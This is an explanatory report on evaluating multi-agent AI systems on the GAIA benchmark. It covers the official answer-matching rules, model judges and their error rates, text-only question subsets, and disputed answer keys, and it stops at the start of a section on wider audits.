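# Evaluating multi-agent language-model systems on the GAIA benchmark: answer marking, process measures and what final-answer accuracy hides

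## The GAIA questions and the agent systems that answer them

GAIA is a benchmark, or standard test, for AI assistants. Its 466 questions resemble tasks a person might give an office assistant, such as looking something up, combining it with a figure from a file or another website, and reporting the result. Each question has one short correct answer, and a small program compares the assistant's final answer with it. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *GAIA* (November 2023). They worked at Meta, Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and datasets) and AutoGPT (an early project for letting a language model act on its own).

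At that time, the system being tested was usually a single language model, with or without tools. Most of the leading entries are now larger systems. In a multi-agent system, several language-model agents with different roles pass work to one another. The models run inside a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code that make a model act as an agent. Such a system may make dozens of model calls and read dozens of web pages before it gives a two-word answer, but its GAIA score is only the percentage of answers that match the key.

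### Questions, levels and the two sets

The paper includes three sample questions, one for each difficulty level. The Level 1 question is about a clinical trial on *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in acne patients, which ran from January to May 2018. The system must find the trial's actual enrollment count on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) website. The correct answer is 90.

The Level 2 question comes with an image of a pint. The assistant must assume that the whole pint is ice cream and work out how many percent its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as reported by Wikipedia in 2020. The answer is +4.6.

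The Level 3 question starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, in which one of two astronauts looks much smaller than the other. The assistant has to identify the smaller one, find that person's NASA astronaut group, and work out which member had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, leaving out anyone who never flew. The answer is "White; 5876", which gives the astronaut's surname and time in space in minutes.

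That last key doesn't match the 2023 version of the question, which also asks for commas as thousands separators and would make the number 5,876. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2024), the ICLR conference version, dropped the instruction and kept the key.

GAIA's questions are meant to be simple in concept but tedious in practice. Question writers had to start from a lasting source, such as a Wikipedia article or an attached spreadsheet, and make sure the answer did not already appear on the internet in plain text. According to the annotators' records, 355 of the questions require web browsing, 154 require code or a calculator, 138 require handling images, sound or video, and 129 require reading specific file types. Many require more than one of these.

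A question's level depends on how many steps and tools its annotator used to solve it. Level 1 questions generally take at most one tool and no more than five steps. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and Level 3 questions may take any number of steps and tools. Mialon and colleagues say that they applied these definitions loosely. For example, the clinical-trial question is at Level 1 although its annotator recorded eight steps. There are 146 questions at Level 1, 245 at Level 2 and 75 at Level 3.

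The answers to GAIA's validation set are public, so developers can test their systems themselves. The maintainers withhold the answers to the test set and score submissions against them. Sources differ by one question on the size of each set. The GAIA paper counts 166 public answers and 300 withheld ones. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026), a paper on research agents, counts 165 validation questions, as does the *GAIA Benchmark* page of HAL, Princeton's leaderboard for agents. For the test set, the software company CustomGPT.ai reports its score out of 301 in *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026). This report uses the counts of 165 and 301, which fit the published percentages exactly.

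### One question, done by a person and by two agents

For the clinical-trial question, the annotator wrote down every step:

1. Search Google for "nih".
2. Click the top link, to the NIH website.
3. Type "h pylori acne" into the site's search box.
4. Open the "More" menu and choose "Clinical Trials".
5. Click the result about *H. pylori* and acne.
6. Check that the dates are January to May 2018.
7. Open the "Tabular View" of the trial.
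8. Scroll down to the actual enrollment and note the number.

The work took eight minutes and one tool, a web browser. This list is a simple trace, the record of a run from the question to the final answer. An AI system's trace also contains the model's messages, each tool call and whatever the tool returned. A person who skipped the date check in the sixth step but happened to open the right trial would also have answered 90, so the two runs can be distinguished only by their traces.

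Hugging Face's Open Deep Research is an example of how a multi-agent system would divide the same work. The company built it in early 2025, in what began as a 24-hour sprint, to reproduce Deep Research, a web-browsing system that OpenAI had just released. It consists of a manager agent and a search agent. *My Notes on Open Deep Researcher* (Gulati, 2025) walks through the code for both. The manager can take up to 12 steps and writes its actions as short Python programs. It has a tool for reading files but no browser, so it uses the search agent for anything on the web. The search agent can take up to 20 steps. It can run a web search, visit a page, scroll, find a word on the page, fetch an archived copy and read files such as PDFs. Both agents make or revise a plan every four steps.

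Hugging Face's *Orchestrate a multi-agent system*, a tutorial for a smaller system of the same design, gives practical reasons for the split. Browsing proceeds one action at a time, so the search agent can make simple, structured tool calls. It also gets a high step limit because it may have to explore many pages. The manager does the planning and thinking, and the tutorial recommends the more flexible code-writing agent for that role.

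The manager and the search agent communicate in ordinary language. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a study of errors in agent traces, reproduces their instructions. The manager reads a description of the search agent as a "team member" for all questions that require browsing. The description advises the manager to give as much context as possible, especially any time frame, and to write a real sentence instead of a string of keywords. The search agent may ask for clarification if it needs more information.

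On the clinical-trial question, the manager would first make a plan to find the trial, confirm the dates and read the actual enrollment. It would then write a request to the search agent, which would do most of what the annotator did by hand and send back a report. The manager would read the report and submit "90".

In this arrangement, no particular agent is responsible for checking the dates. Unlike a person working alone, the manager has to pass them on to the search agent. If it leaves them out of its request, the search agent may pick another trial on the same bacterium and report that trial's enrollment accurately. The manager can catch the mistake only if the search agent's report includes the trial's dates and the manager compares them with those in the question.

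Gulati also ran the system once on a real validation question, about where a species of aquarium fish had been found in the wild. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, the manager produced a five-part plan: identify the species, send the search agent to the US Geological Survey's records, extract the locations, match them to ZIP codes, and format the list. The run took 2 minutes and 24 seconds, used about 45,000 input tokens (word fragments) and 3,000 output tokens, cost about six cents, and produced the right answer.

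Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) reports a final-answer accuracy of 55.15% on the whole validation set, which is the share of questions whose final answer the scorer marks correct. *ResearStudio* (2025), a paper on a rival system, lists the Hugging Face system's results by level as 67.92%, 53.49% and 34.62%, which correspond to 36 of 53 questions, 46 of 86 and 9 of 26, or 91 of 165 in all.

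The scaffold accounts for much of that figure. When Hugging Face had the agents write their actions as structured data instead of code, and changed nothing else, accuracy fell to 33%. The choice of model also matters. *From Inertia to Objectivity* reports that the system reached 59.39% with GPT-4.1, seven more correct answers than the original result, but still got 9 of 26 at Level 3.

### Scores in 2023 and in 2026

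The original paper's main comparison is between human respondents, who scored 92%, and GPT-4 with plugins, which scored 15%. Plugins were add-on tools for tasks such as web browsing and computation. GPT-4 could not yet choose among them, so the researchers picked a suitable set by hand for each question. They call the result an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 might do with good automatic selection, and warn that it was hard to reproduce because plugins kept changing or disappearing from the store.

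GAIA's human score comes from the annotators who checked its questions. After one annotator had written a question and its answer, two new annotators answered it independently. A question counted as valid if both gave the original answer, or if one did and the other had made a mistake. The human score is the share of the new annotators' attempts on valid questions that were correct. At least one of the two attempts on every valid question was correct by definition, so the score could not have been below 50%. It measures how often careful people make mistakes on questions already shown to be answerable, rather than on the questions as first written, some of which the team had to repair or discard.

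The table gives the 2023 results by level, in percent, with the top leaderboard entry of 2026 in the last row.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no tools | 13.0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4, no tools | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Search engine, first page of results | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |
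| CustomGPT.ai, June 2026 (test set only) | 97.85 | 91.82 | 87.76 |

People took about 7 minutes to answer a Level 1 question and nearly 18 minutes to answer a Level 3 question. AutoGPT, the only system tested in 2023 that chose its own tools, scored lower on Level 2 questions than GPT-4 without tools.

These baselines are now out of date. On 28 July 2026, the top entry on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard*, which covers the test set, had a score of 93.36% and was dated 3 June 2026. CustomGPT.ai, which built the system, reports this as 281 correct answers out of 301. The company counts 44 of 49 correct at Level 3, while the leaderboard's percentage for that level corresponds to 43. Only the company's count is consistent with the leaderboard's overall score.

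The lead is narrow. In April 2026 the tracking site Steel.dev listed two systems at 92.36%, three questions fewer.

The 2023 gap between people and machines on GAIA has closed, with the best system now scoring 93% and people 92%. These scores do not quite establish that machines have overtaken people, because the human score averages all attempts on the valid questions, whereas the leaderboard lists only a system's best run, and only on the test set. At Levels 2 and 3 the two are nearly equal in any case. Little room remains for final-answer accuracy to separate the best systems from one another, and Hugging Face has already closed the validation-set leaderboard as "no longer informative".

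### Why GAIA marks only the answer

A leaderboard submission must contain an identifier and an answer for each question. Entrants may also include a reasoning trace, but it does not affect the score.

Mialon and colleagues discuss this choice among the limitations of their benchmark. They saw no obvious and simple way to grade the many possible routes to a question's one right answer, and they put ease of use first. On the clinical-trial question, for example, one assistant might start from Google, another from the trial register and a third from a published article about the trial. All three could properly arrive at 90, but a grader who used the annotator's eight steps as a template would mark down at least two of them.

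The GAIA paper also raises doubts about other ways of marking answers. Human grading becomes less feasible as tasks grow longer and harder. Grading by a language model, the paper argues, depends on having a judge stronger than the systems under test, and such judges have subtle biases, for instance towards whichever option they see first. A short, unique answer avoids these problems. The paper adds that GAIA is robust to the randomness with which language models produce text, because only the final answer counts. That is true for differences in wording, but the same system can still get a question right in one run and wrong in another.

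Marking only the final answer gives credit to every route that reaches it, including poor ones. In a mild example from the 2023 tests, GPT-4 without tools solved some Level 1 questions for which the annotators had browsed the web, mostly because it had memorised facts needed for the intermediate steps. The GAIA paper lists the ability to check the trace as one of its protections against memorised answers. Because traces are optional, that protection works only when an entrant supplies one and somebody reads it.

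They did expect people or models to grade traces later, and gave two reasons why GAIA would suit this. Its questions rarely require expert knowledge, so graders need no special training. Graders can also rely on the known answer, and verifying a solution is often faster than finding one. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because graders can use the known answer to check the last line of a trace, but it gives them little help in judging whether the earlier lines justify that last line.

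The paper also addresses an objection that matters a great deal for multi-agent systems. Many GAIA tasks involve separate modules, such as an image classifier or a web browser, and a score for the whole system does not show which one failed. The paper argues that coupling language models to external tools might not last, since future models may absorb those abilities, as models that handle both text and images had begun to do. It describes GAIA's aim as "evaluating AI systems rather than the current architectural standard".

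This reply is a sound defence of the ranking, because a user who wants the enrollment count does not care which component found it. The forecast about architecture has been less accurate. The leading entries that Steel.dev tracked in April 2026 were mostly ensembles of several companies' models, and the site cautions that their scores usually cannot be credited to any one of them. The reply also does not help a developer fix a system. Suppose Open Deep Research gave a wrong enrollment count. The manager may have left out the dates, the search agent may have opened the wrong trial, or the search agent may have copied the planned enrollment instead of the actual one. Each fault needs a different fix, but all three receive the same GAIA score of zero.

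Telling them apart requires a process measure, which is any measurement of how a run went. Some are simple counts, like the time, tokens and cost that Gulati noted. Others require several runs. The *Benchmark* page of Princeton's HAL lists consistency across repeated runs and robustness to changes in a task's format, along with whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Other measures require judgement. Deshpande and colleagues had annotators read traces step by step, mark each error and its location, and rate every run from 1 to 5 for reliability, security, adherence to instructions and quality of planning.

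Reading traces is slow, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model instructed to grade an answer or a trace. A judge that compares a final answer with the answer key still measures final-answer accuracy, but it accepts more variation in wording than the official scorer does. If the judge instead reads the trace and rates the plan, it produces a process measure, usually without a key to the steps.

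## How answers are marked: the official program and model graders

A short Python program, which Hugging Face publishes alongside the leaderboard, marks GAIA answers. It takes only the system's answer and the key, not the question, and returns true if the two are equal after some light cleaning and false otherwise. Mialon and colleagues call this method "quasi exact match".

The form of the key determines which cleaning applies. If Python can read the key as a number, the program uses its number rule. It treats any other key that contains a comma or semicolon as a list, and everything else as a string, meaning ordinary text.

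### The number, list and string rules

When the key is a number, the program deletes every dollar sign, percent sign and comma from the answer and tries to convert the rest into a number. If the conversion fails, it substitutes infinity, which matches no ordinary key, so the answer is marked wrong. If it succeeds, the number must equal the key exactly, with no margin for rounding. For the clinical trial with 90 participants, answers of 91 and 900 are both marked wrong.

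This rule allows some differences in formatting. One question in the GAIA paper asks for a fast-food chain's food sales in dollars with two decimal places, and the reference answer is 89706.00. GPT-4's answer began with a dollar sign, which the program deletes. An answer of "89706" would also pass, even without the requested decimals.

The rule can also accept an incomplete answer. In the ice-cream question, the assistant has to say whether the butterfat content is above or below the standard, and the key is +4.6. Python converts "+4.6" and "4.6" to the same number, so an assistant that answered "4.6" without working out the direction would still pass. An assistant that wrote the decimal with a comma, as many Europeans do, would fail, because the program deletes the comma and turns "4,6" into 46.

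When the key is a list, the program splits both the key and the answer at every comma and semicolon. The two must have the same number of parts, and every part must match when compared in order. Where a part of the key is a number, the program applies the number rule. For other parts, it ignores spaces and capitalization but not punctuation.

The program applies the list rule to any key that contains a comma. If a question writer stored a plain number as "5,876", the program would treat it as a list of two items, 5 and 876, and reject the answer "5876".

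For a string key, the program removes spaces and punctuation from both the answer and the key and converts them to lowercase. According to a comment in the code, spaces are removed so that "sea gull" matches "seagull". The program doesn't expand abbreviations, strip accents or recognise synonyms. The 2025 paper *Memento* describes the leaderboard's cleaning as removing articles too, but the code has no such step, so "Castle" fails against the key "The Castle". Removing punctuation can occasionally let a wrong answer pass, as "34" would for the key "3/4".

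The table applies these rules to several answers.

| Key | Answer | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | $90 | Right | The program deletes the dollar sign |
| 90 | 90.0 | Right | Same number |
| 90 | 90 participants | Wrong | The text does not convert to a number |
| 90 | ninety | Wrong | The text does not convert to a number |
| White; 5876 | White, 5876 | Right | Commas and semicolons both separate parts |
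| White; 5876 | White; 5,876 | Wrong | Three parts instead of two |
| White; 5876 | Ed White; 5876 | Wrong | The first parts differ |
| orange, white | white, orange | Wrong | The order differs |
| orange, white | orange and white | Wrong | One part instead of two |
| Saint Petersburg | saint-petersburg | Right | Only capitals, spacing and punctuation differ |
| Saint Petersburg | St. Petersburg | Wrong | The letters differ |

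The comma in "5,876" in the astronaut example is an easy mistake to make. The answer would pass as a plain number, because the number rule deletes commas. In a list, the program splits the answer at commas before it applies the number rule, so it reads "5,876" as two items, "5" and "876".

The 2023 printing of the question asked for this comma, so an assistant that followed the instruction would have failed. The released question doesn't seem to have this problem. *OWL* (2025), a paper on a multi-agent system, reproduces the question from its own test runs without the instruction about commas. The annotator's notes, which *OWL* also reproduces, end with "5,876m". A person who copied that answer would have been marked wrong, since either the comma or the unit was enough to fail it.

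The St. Petersburg example comes from a real run. One GAIA question asks for the city where certain Vietnamese insect specimens ended up, with its name written without abbreviations. *Auto-Eval Judge* (Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the answer that Microsoft's multi-agent system Magentic-One gave, which was "St. Petersburg". The system found the right city but abbreviated its name, so the official scorer marks the answer wrong, just as it would mark "Moscow".

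### From a full reply to a short answer

The scorer needs only the answer, but language models usually include an explanation. GAIA's standard prompt therefore instructs the model to report its thoughts and then finish with "FINAL ANSWER:" and the answer. The answer should be a number, as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. Numbers should have no commas or units, and text should have no articles or abbreviations, unless the question specifies otherwise.

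The prompt's formatting rules don't fully match the scorer's. The prompt prohibits dollar signs and thousands commas, but the scorer ignores both in a plain number. The prompt also prohibits articles and abbreviations, and the scorer makes no allowance for those. For text answers, the prompt calls for "the digits in plain text", which could mean either "5" or "five", and the scorer treats these as different answers.

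The scorer also does not extract the answer from a reply. The Hugging Face leaderboard requires entrants to submit the answer in its own field, so they have to extract it themselves. If their code looks for "FINAL ANSWER:" and the model wrote "The answer is 90", the code may submit the whole reply or nothing. If the model writes "FINAL ANSWER:" twice, once in its reasoning, the code may extract the wrong answer.

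Whether stray punctuation makes an answer fail depends on whether the correct answer is a string, a number or a list. The prompt's template shows the answer in square brackets, and a model might copy them. "[Saint Petersburg]" would still pass because the string rule removes punctuation. "[90]" would fail because it doesn't convert to a number, and "[orange, white]" would fail because the list rule keeps the brackets. A full stop at the end doesn't affect the marking of a name or a number, but it makes "orange, white." fail.

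In a multi-agent system, the agent that finds a fact may not be the one that writes the answer. If the search agent reports "90 participants" and the manager submits those words as the final answer, the answer scores zero even though the research was correct.

In *KAIJU*, Guerin and Guerin (2026) ran into the formatting problem on a large scale. In their system, also called KAIJU, a language model plans a set of tool calls and separate software carries them out. They tested it on 127 GAIA questions that don't require images, sound or other attached files, and compared it with ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. Both used GPT-4.1 as the main model. KAIJU answered 20 questions correctly (15.7%) and ReAct answered 16 (12.6%).

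Those are very low scores for 2026. Hugging Face's Open Deep Research reached 59.39% with GPT-4.1 on the whole validation set, though with different tools. Guerin and Guerin say their system writes reasoned replies with context, and they did not alter it for the test. They also say many answers marked wrong contained the correct value inside a longer response, and they conclude that most failures were format mismatches rather than design faults.

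They may be right, but they don't report how many of the 107 failed answers contained the correct value. Without that count, we can't tell how much the 15.7% reflects research ability and how much it reflects formatting. The comparison with ReAct is uncertain for the same reason. KAIJU leads by four questions, all from Level 3, where it got 4 of 19 right and ReAct got none. If correct values were only slightly more common among ReAct's 111 failures than among KAIJU's 107, the order could reverse. Adding GAIA's prompt and a simple extraction step, or having a person read the 218 failed answers, would have settled the question.

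### What a model judge accepts

A language model can recognise the right answer in a long reply. Many papers now use one as a judge, either in place of the official scorer or after it.

The instructions for a model grader can be very short. *ToolAnchor* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, includes a judge prompt for GAIA. The grader receives the question, the answer key and the predicted answer, and must reply only "Correct" if the two answers are equivalent or "Incorrect" if they are not. The paper calls this the benchmark's official prompt, but GAIA's official method is the Python program.

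The prompt doesn't define "equivalent". "90 participants" is clearly equivalent to 90. "St. Petersburg" names the same city as "Saint Petersburg", but if the question says not to use abbreviations, a judge could reasonably accept or reject it. Bhonsle and colleagues' judge, which breaks each question into a checklist, rejected it because of the abbreviation. So a model judge can be as strict as the scorer when its instructions tell it to check answers against the question's wording.

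*PoTRE* (2026), a paper on reasoning methods, lists correct answers from other tests that exact matching rejected and a judge accepted. Some are the same answer in another form, such as 7/5 for 1.4 or "Option I" for "I", and GAIA's scorer would reject these too. Another answer, "Aspergillosis", names a specific fungal infection where the key was "Fungal infection". To accept it, the judge has to decide that the extra detail is true or that it doesn't matter, and the key doesn't give enough information to decide either.

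A similar case came up on GAIA itself when Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Flow*, used GPT-4o to judge the answers of several agents. For one question the key was "THE CASTLE" and the agent answered "INT. THE CASTLE - DAY", the film-script heading for a daytime scene inside the castle. GPT-4o assessed the core location as right but the format as not an exact match. The researchers checked by hand any answer GPT-4o labelled "partially correct" and counted it as correct if it included the key. Under this deliberately generous rule they accepted the agent's answer, which the official scorer would have rejected.

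Checking whether an answer includes the key works well for a scene heading. It is riskier for numbers, because "between 90 and 120" includes 90 but doesn't answer the question. A program would mark that answer correct, though a person applying the rule would probably notice the problem. The rule also makes the score depend on a few personal decisions. Wang and colleagues tested whether a small model trained on tool use could improve an agent by choosing its first tool call. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the agent's model, the score rose from 55.34% to 57.28%, or from 57 to 59 correct answers out of 103. The paper doesn't report how many answers needed a manual decision, and two of them would be enough to produce that gain. The result for the small model Qwen3-4B, which rose from 11 correct answers to 22, depends much less on how the researchers treated borderline cases.

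### How often judges are wrong

The best evidence for model marking on GAIA comes from *DAGent* (2026), which describes a multi-agent research system that adds new search tasks only after evaluating earlier ones. To mark three benchmarks in a similar way, the researchers replaced the official scorer with GPT-4o-mini, using GPT-4.1 as a tie-breaker for borderline answers, and then checked the models' marks against human judgments.

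For each benchmark they drew 50 answers, about half of them correct, from their own system and four others. Three volunteers had to mark each answer right or wrong against the key, without knowing the judge's verdict. On GAIA, the judge agreed with the majority of the volunteers on 49 of 50 answers (98%).

The paper also gives this result as a Cohen's kappa of 0.96. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders after subtracting what chance alone would produce:

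κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With half the answers correct, two graders marking at random would agree about half the time, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.96. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

This is a strong result, but it has two limits. The sample is small, and one error in 50 answers is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%. The overall agreement also includes many easy cases where the judge adds nothing to the official scorer, such as an answer of "90" when the key is "90", or an answer that is plainly a different city. The judge's accuracy matters most on answers that the scorer rejects but a person might accept, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 50 were of that kind.

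The judge's task is also much easier with an answer key, because it only has to compare two short texts. Without a key, it has to know or find the answer itself. Bhonsle and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question and the final answer, but no key, for 42 Level 1 runs, about half of which had succeeded. GPT-4o agreed with the human verdict on only 24.

Model judges make characteristic mistakes even when they have an answer key. For *RUMBA* (2026), a benchmark of how well Russian-language assistants remember their users, a linguist sorted the cases where a judge and a human annotator disagreed. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, 21 of about 96 disagreements were wrong answers that the judge passed, and only one was a correct answer that it failed. A second judge, POLLUX, made two mistakes of each type among about 77 disagreements. These are shares of the disagreements, not of all answers, and RUMBA's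 answers differ from GAIA's. Still, the results show that one judge's mistakes can be mostly lenient while another's, on the same test, are not.

A model judge's own knowledge can also interfere with marking against the key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines this failure using materials that include deliberately false keys. One key gives "Joyce John II" as the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup and is paired with the answer "Gianluigi Buffon". Buffon did win the award, but a judge comparing the answer with the key has to mark it wrong. On GAIA this would matter mainly for questions whose keys are wrong, because a judge might then override the key for some systems' answers and not for others.

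Some prompts guard against this. *ToolAnchor*'s prompt for BrowseComp, another web-research benchmark, tells the judge to extract the final answer, explain any meaningful difference from the answer key, and not to solve the problem itself. The paper's GAIA prompt includes none of these instructions.

The effect of a judge's errors on a score depends on how good the system is. Suppose a share p of its answers is truly correct, the judge wrongly rejects a share m of the correct answers, and it wrongly accepts a share f of the incorrect ones. The reported score will then be, on average:

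reported score = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

For illustration, suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect ones. A system that is actually right 15% of the time would score about 19%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score just under 89%. The weak system's score rises because most of its answers are wrong and the judge accepts some of them.

If the judge's error rates are the same for every system, its mistakes narrow the gaps between systems but on average don't change their order. The order can change if the rates differ, for example because the judge is more inclined to accept one system's long, confident replies. Strict marking can also change the order. It almost never accepts a wrong answer, so f is close to zero, but m can be very large for a system like KAIJU that doesn't produce short answers.

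### Judges used only as a second opinion

Some evaluation software keeps the official rules and adds a judge as a fallback. OpenJarvis' *gaia_exact* scoring module reproduces the number, list and string rules almost line for line, and uses a language model when those rules can't determine whether an answer is correct. *OmniGAIA* (2026), a separate benchmark for agents that handle sound, images and video, also uses a judge where exact matching is insufficient. Its agents mark their final answer with a pair of tags, and the judge receives only the last 20 words of the prediction. This limit keeps out long explanations, but it would also cut off an answer followed by more than 20 words of comment.

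A fallback judge saves money, since most correct answers never reach it. It also makes the marking one-sided, because the judge can overturn a rejection by the rules but not an acceptance. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions about Indian financial regulation, distinguishes three ways of scoring the same answers. Strict marking uses fixed rules, judge-only marking uses the judge's verdict in every case, and the combined method counts an answer as correct if either the rules or the judge accepts it.

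The combined score cannot be lower than the strict one, because the judge can overturn a failure but not a pass. If the rules wrongly pass an answer, such as "34" for "3/4", the judge does not review it. Any answer the judge wrongly accepts adds another error. The study uses the combined score to check how sensitive its results are, not as the authoritative figure. A GAIA score from a fallback judge is best read the same way, as an upper estimate of what the official scorer would have given.

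In that study, "strict" marking includes a fuzzy comparison that accepts answers whose words overlap enough with the key's. It would accept "St. Petersburg" for "Saint Petersburg", which seems reasonable, but also "orange" for "orange, white", because the comparison gives full marks when one text contains all the words of the other. GAIA's scorer rejects both answers.

### The 103-question text-only subset

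Both *DAGent*, in its main experiments, and Wang and colleagues used 103 of the 165 questions in the validation set. They left out the other 62 because their agents worked only with text. Wang and colleagues took the list of questions from the code of WebThinker, an earlier research agent.

"Text-only" doesn't always mean the same questions, however. Guerin and Guerin excluded 38 questions and kept 127. The table shows how the sets compare.

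| Set | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole validation set | 53 | 86 | 26 | 165 |
| Text-only, 127 questions | 42 | 66 | 19 | 127 |
| Text-only, 103 questions | 39 | 52 | 12 | 103 |

*DAGent* describes all 62 of its omitted questions as having attached images, sound or documents, which is hard to reconcile with the larger subset. Bhonsle and colleagues found 42 Level 1 questions without such attachments, the same number as Guerin and Guerin. The other 24 questions missing from the smaller subset may require an image or video that the assistant has to find online, or they may have been left out for another reason.

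The smaller subset of 103 questions is easier on average because it includes 74% of the Level 1 questions but only 46% of those at Level 3. This mix alone has a modest effect. If Open Deep Research had the same accuracy at each level as on the whole set, its original score of 55.15% would rise to about 56.8% on the subset. Removing questions that a text-only system can't attempt has a larger effect.

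Three published scores of about 55% show what this does to comparisons.

| System | Questions | Marked by | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Deep Research | 165 | Official scorer | 91 | 55.15% |
| *DAGent*, with Qwen3-32B | 103 | GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-4.1 for borderline cases | 57 | 55.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet agent, tested by Wang and colleagues | 103 | GPT-4o, with manual checks | 57 | 55.34% |

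These results would look like a tie on a leaderboard, but Open Deep Research answered 34 more questions correctly. If the omitted questions counted as wrong, the other two systems would score 34.5% on the whole set. That score would understate their ability to do text research, which is why the subset exists, but it would fairly measure them as the general assistants GAIA is meant to test.

The difference in marking is harder to correct for. Readers can recalculate a percentage for a different number of questions, but the published scores don't show how many of the 57 answers the official scorer would have rejected. The *DAGent* study compares its judge with people, not with the official scorer, so it gives no way to convert one score into the other. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe their measure as GAIA's official success rate.

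Scores within a single paper can be compared more reliably, because the same judge marks every system on the same questions. *DAGent* ran its own system and several rival designs with the same model, Qwen3-32B. Its system got 57 of the 103 questions right, and the closest rival, FlowSearch, got 53. If the judge errs on about one answer in 50, roughly two of each system's 103 marks would be wrong. The four-question lead is therefore plausibly real but not certain, even before allowing for variation between runs.

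The paper's later comparison on all 165 questions is weaker. *DAGent* used GPT-5 and was given added tools for reading images, documents and sound, but the rivals' scores came from other papers. The three runners-up scored between 82.4% and 83.0%, a difference of one question, so a single answer like "INT. THE CASTLE - DAY" could decide their order.

### Choosing between strict and tolerant marking

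The official scorer costs almost nothing to run, gives the same result every time, and lets anyone with a system's answers and the answer key reproduce its score. It doesn't depend on a commercial model that its maker may change or withdraw. It also applies the same published rules to every entrant, which matters most for a public ranking. A system can't gain marks by listing several possible answers or by presenting a vague answer persuasively.

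The official program's main weakness is that it doesn't distinguish failing to find an answer from failing to format it correctly. Mialon and colleagues expected this to matter little, because models at the level of GPT-4 easily followed the format. They are probably still right about systems built with GAIA in mind, but the problem can make the score nearly meaningless for a system tested without adaptation, such as KAIJU.

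A model judge separates the two skills better, and *DAGent*'s test suggests a cheap model can do this with few errors when it has the answer key. A model judge suits researchers who want to know whether a new design finds more correct answers and who apply the same judge to every version. But its marks depend on the choice of model, the wording of the prompt and how borderline answers are treated, all of which vary between papers.

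Researchers can use both the official scorer and a model judge. The official scorer marks an answer in a fraction of a second, and final answers are short enough to publish. A paper can therefore report the official score on all 165 questions and separately list the extra answers that a judge would accept. Readers can then compare the official score with those in other papers and check the judge's decisions. The marking method hardly matters if the two scores are close, but if they are far apart, somebody should read the disputed answers before drawing any conclusion about the agents.

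## Audits of the answer key, reported scores and leaked answers

A GAIA score can be misleading even when the official scorer works as intended. The answer key may be wrong, the developer may have reported the best of several attempts, or the agent may have found the answer on a web page that reproduces the benchmark. Finding these problems requires an audit of the questions, the stored runs or the traces, because a list of final answers doesn't show them.

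### How annotators checked the questions

Most of the work of building GAIA went into making sure each question had a single correct answer. Writers rarely notice ambiguities in their own questions. Mialon and colleagues give the example of a question that depends on a web page but doesn't specify which version, when different versions lead to different answers. The ice-cream question avoids this problem by specifying the butterfat standard as Wikipedia reported it in 2020.

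To find such problems, the team had two new annotators independently answer each of 623 drafted questions.

| Result of the check | Share of the 623 drafts |
|---|---|
| Both new annotators gave the writer's answer | 55% |
| One gave the writer's answer and the other did not | 27% |
| Neither gave the writer's answer | 18% |

The team counted 68% of the draft questions as valid without changes. These were the 55% with full agreement, plus the roughly half of split cases in which the team attributed the disagreement to an annotator's mistake. The valid share was 75% at Level 1, 68% at Level 2 and 47% at Level 3, the hardest level.

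The team repaired the other questions where it could and removed the rest. Mialon and colleagues say that disagreements generally needed only a simple fix, but removal seems to have been common, judging by their totals. About 424 drafts were valid, and the finished benchmark has 466 questions. If all 466 came from the original drafts, the team removed 157 drafts and repaired at least about 40. Removals would outnumber repairs unless the team also discarded many valid questions for other reasons.

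Any remaining errors are most likely in the repaired questions, because the GAIA paper doesn't describe a second round of independent answers for those questions. Level 3 probably has a disproportionate share of these errors.

Agreement between three people is good evidence that a question is clear and that its answer could be found in 2023. It is weaker evidence that the answer is true, since all three may have relied on the same mistaken page. The pages they used may also disappear within a few years. Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to decay as sources disappeared from the web and answers entered training data, and they suggested removing broken questions and adding new ones every year. This doesn't seem to have happened, since the validation and test sets that developers reported on in 2026 were within one question of their 2023 sizes.

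### Disputed answers

Users have since reported possible wrong answers in the public key in five threads on the dataset's Hugging Face discussion page. Four of the threads each identify one question by its code, and the fifth is titled "Wrong answers in some tasks". Another thread proposes an edit to the file that holds the validation questions.

These reports are allegations, and some may be mistaken, for example because a user misread the question or consulted a page that has changed since 2023. The validation set includes the annotators' steps, so anyone can retrace them to check whether the key or the complaint is right.

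If all four complaints about specific questions were correct, they would affect 2.4% of the validation set. That error rate hardly mattered when GPT-4 scored 15%, but it matters more now that a few questions separate the leading systems.

Outsiders can't check the test set in the same way because Hugging Face withholds its answers and its annotators' notes. For illustration, an error rate of 2.4% would mean about seven wrong answers in the key for the 301 test questions. The top system of June 2026 missed 20 questions, so that many errors could account for about a third of its apparent failures. Nobody has published the evidence needed to check this.

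A wrong answer in the key affects systems unequally, because a system that researched the question properly loses the mark while one that memorised or copied the key gains it. An answer that matches a key known to be wrong is therefore a warning sign of contamination, although the system could also have made the same mistake as the question writer.

### What two wider audits found

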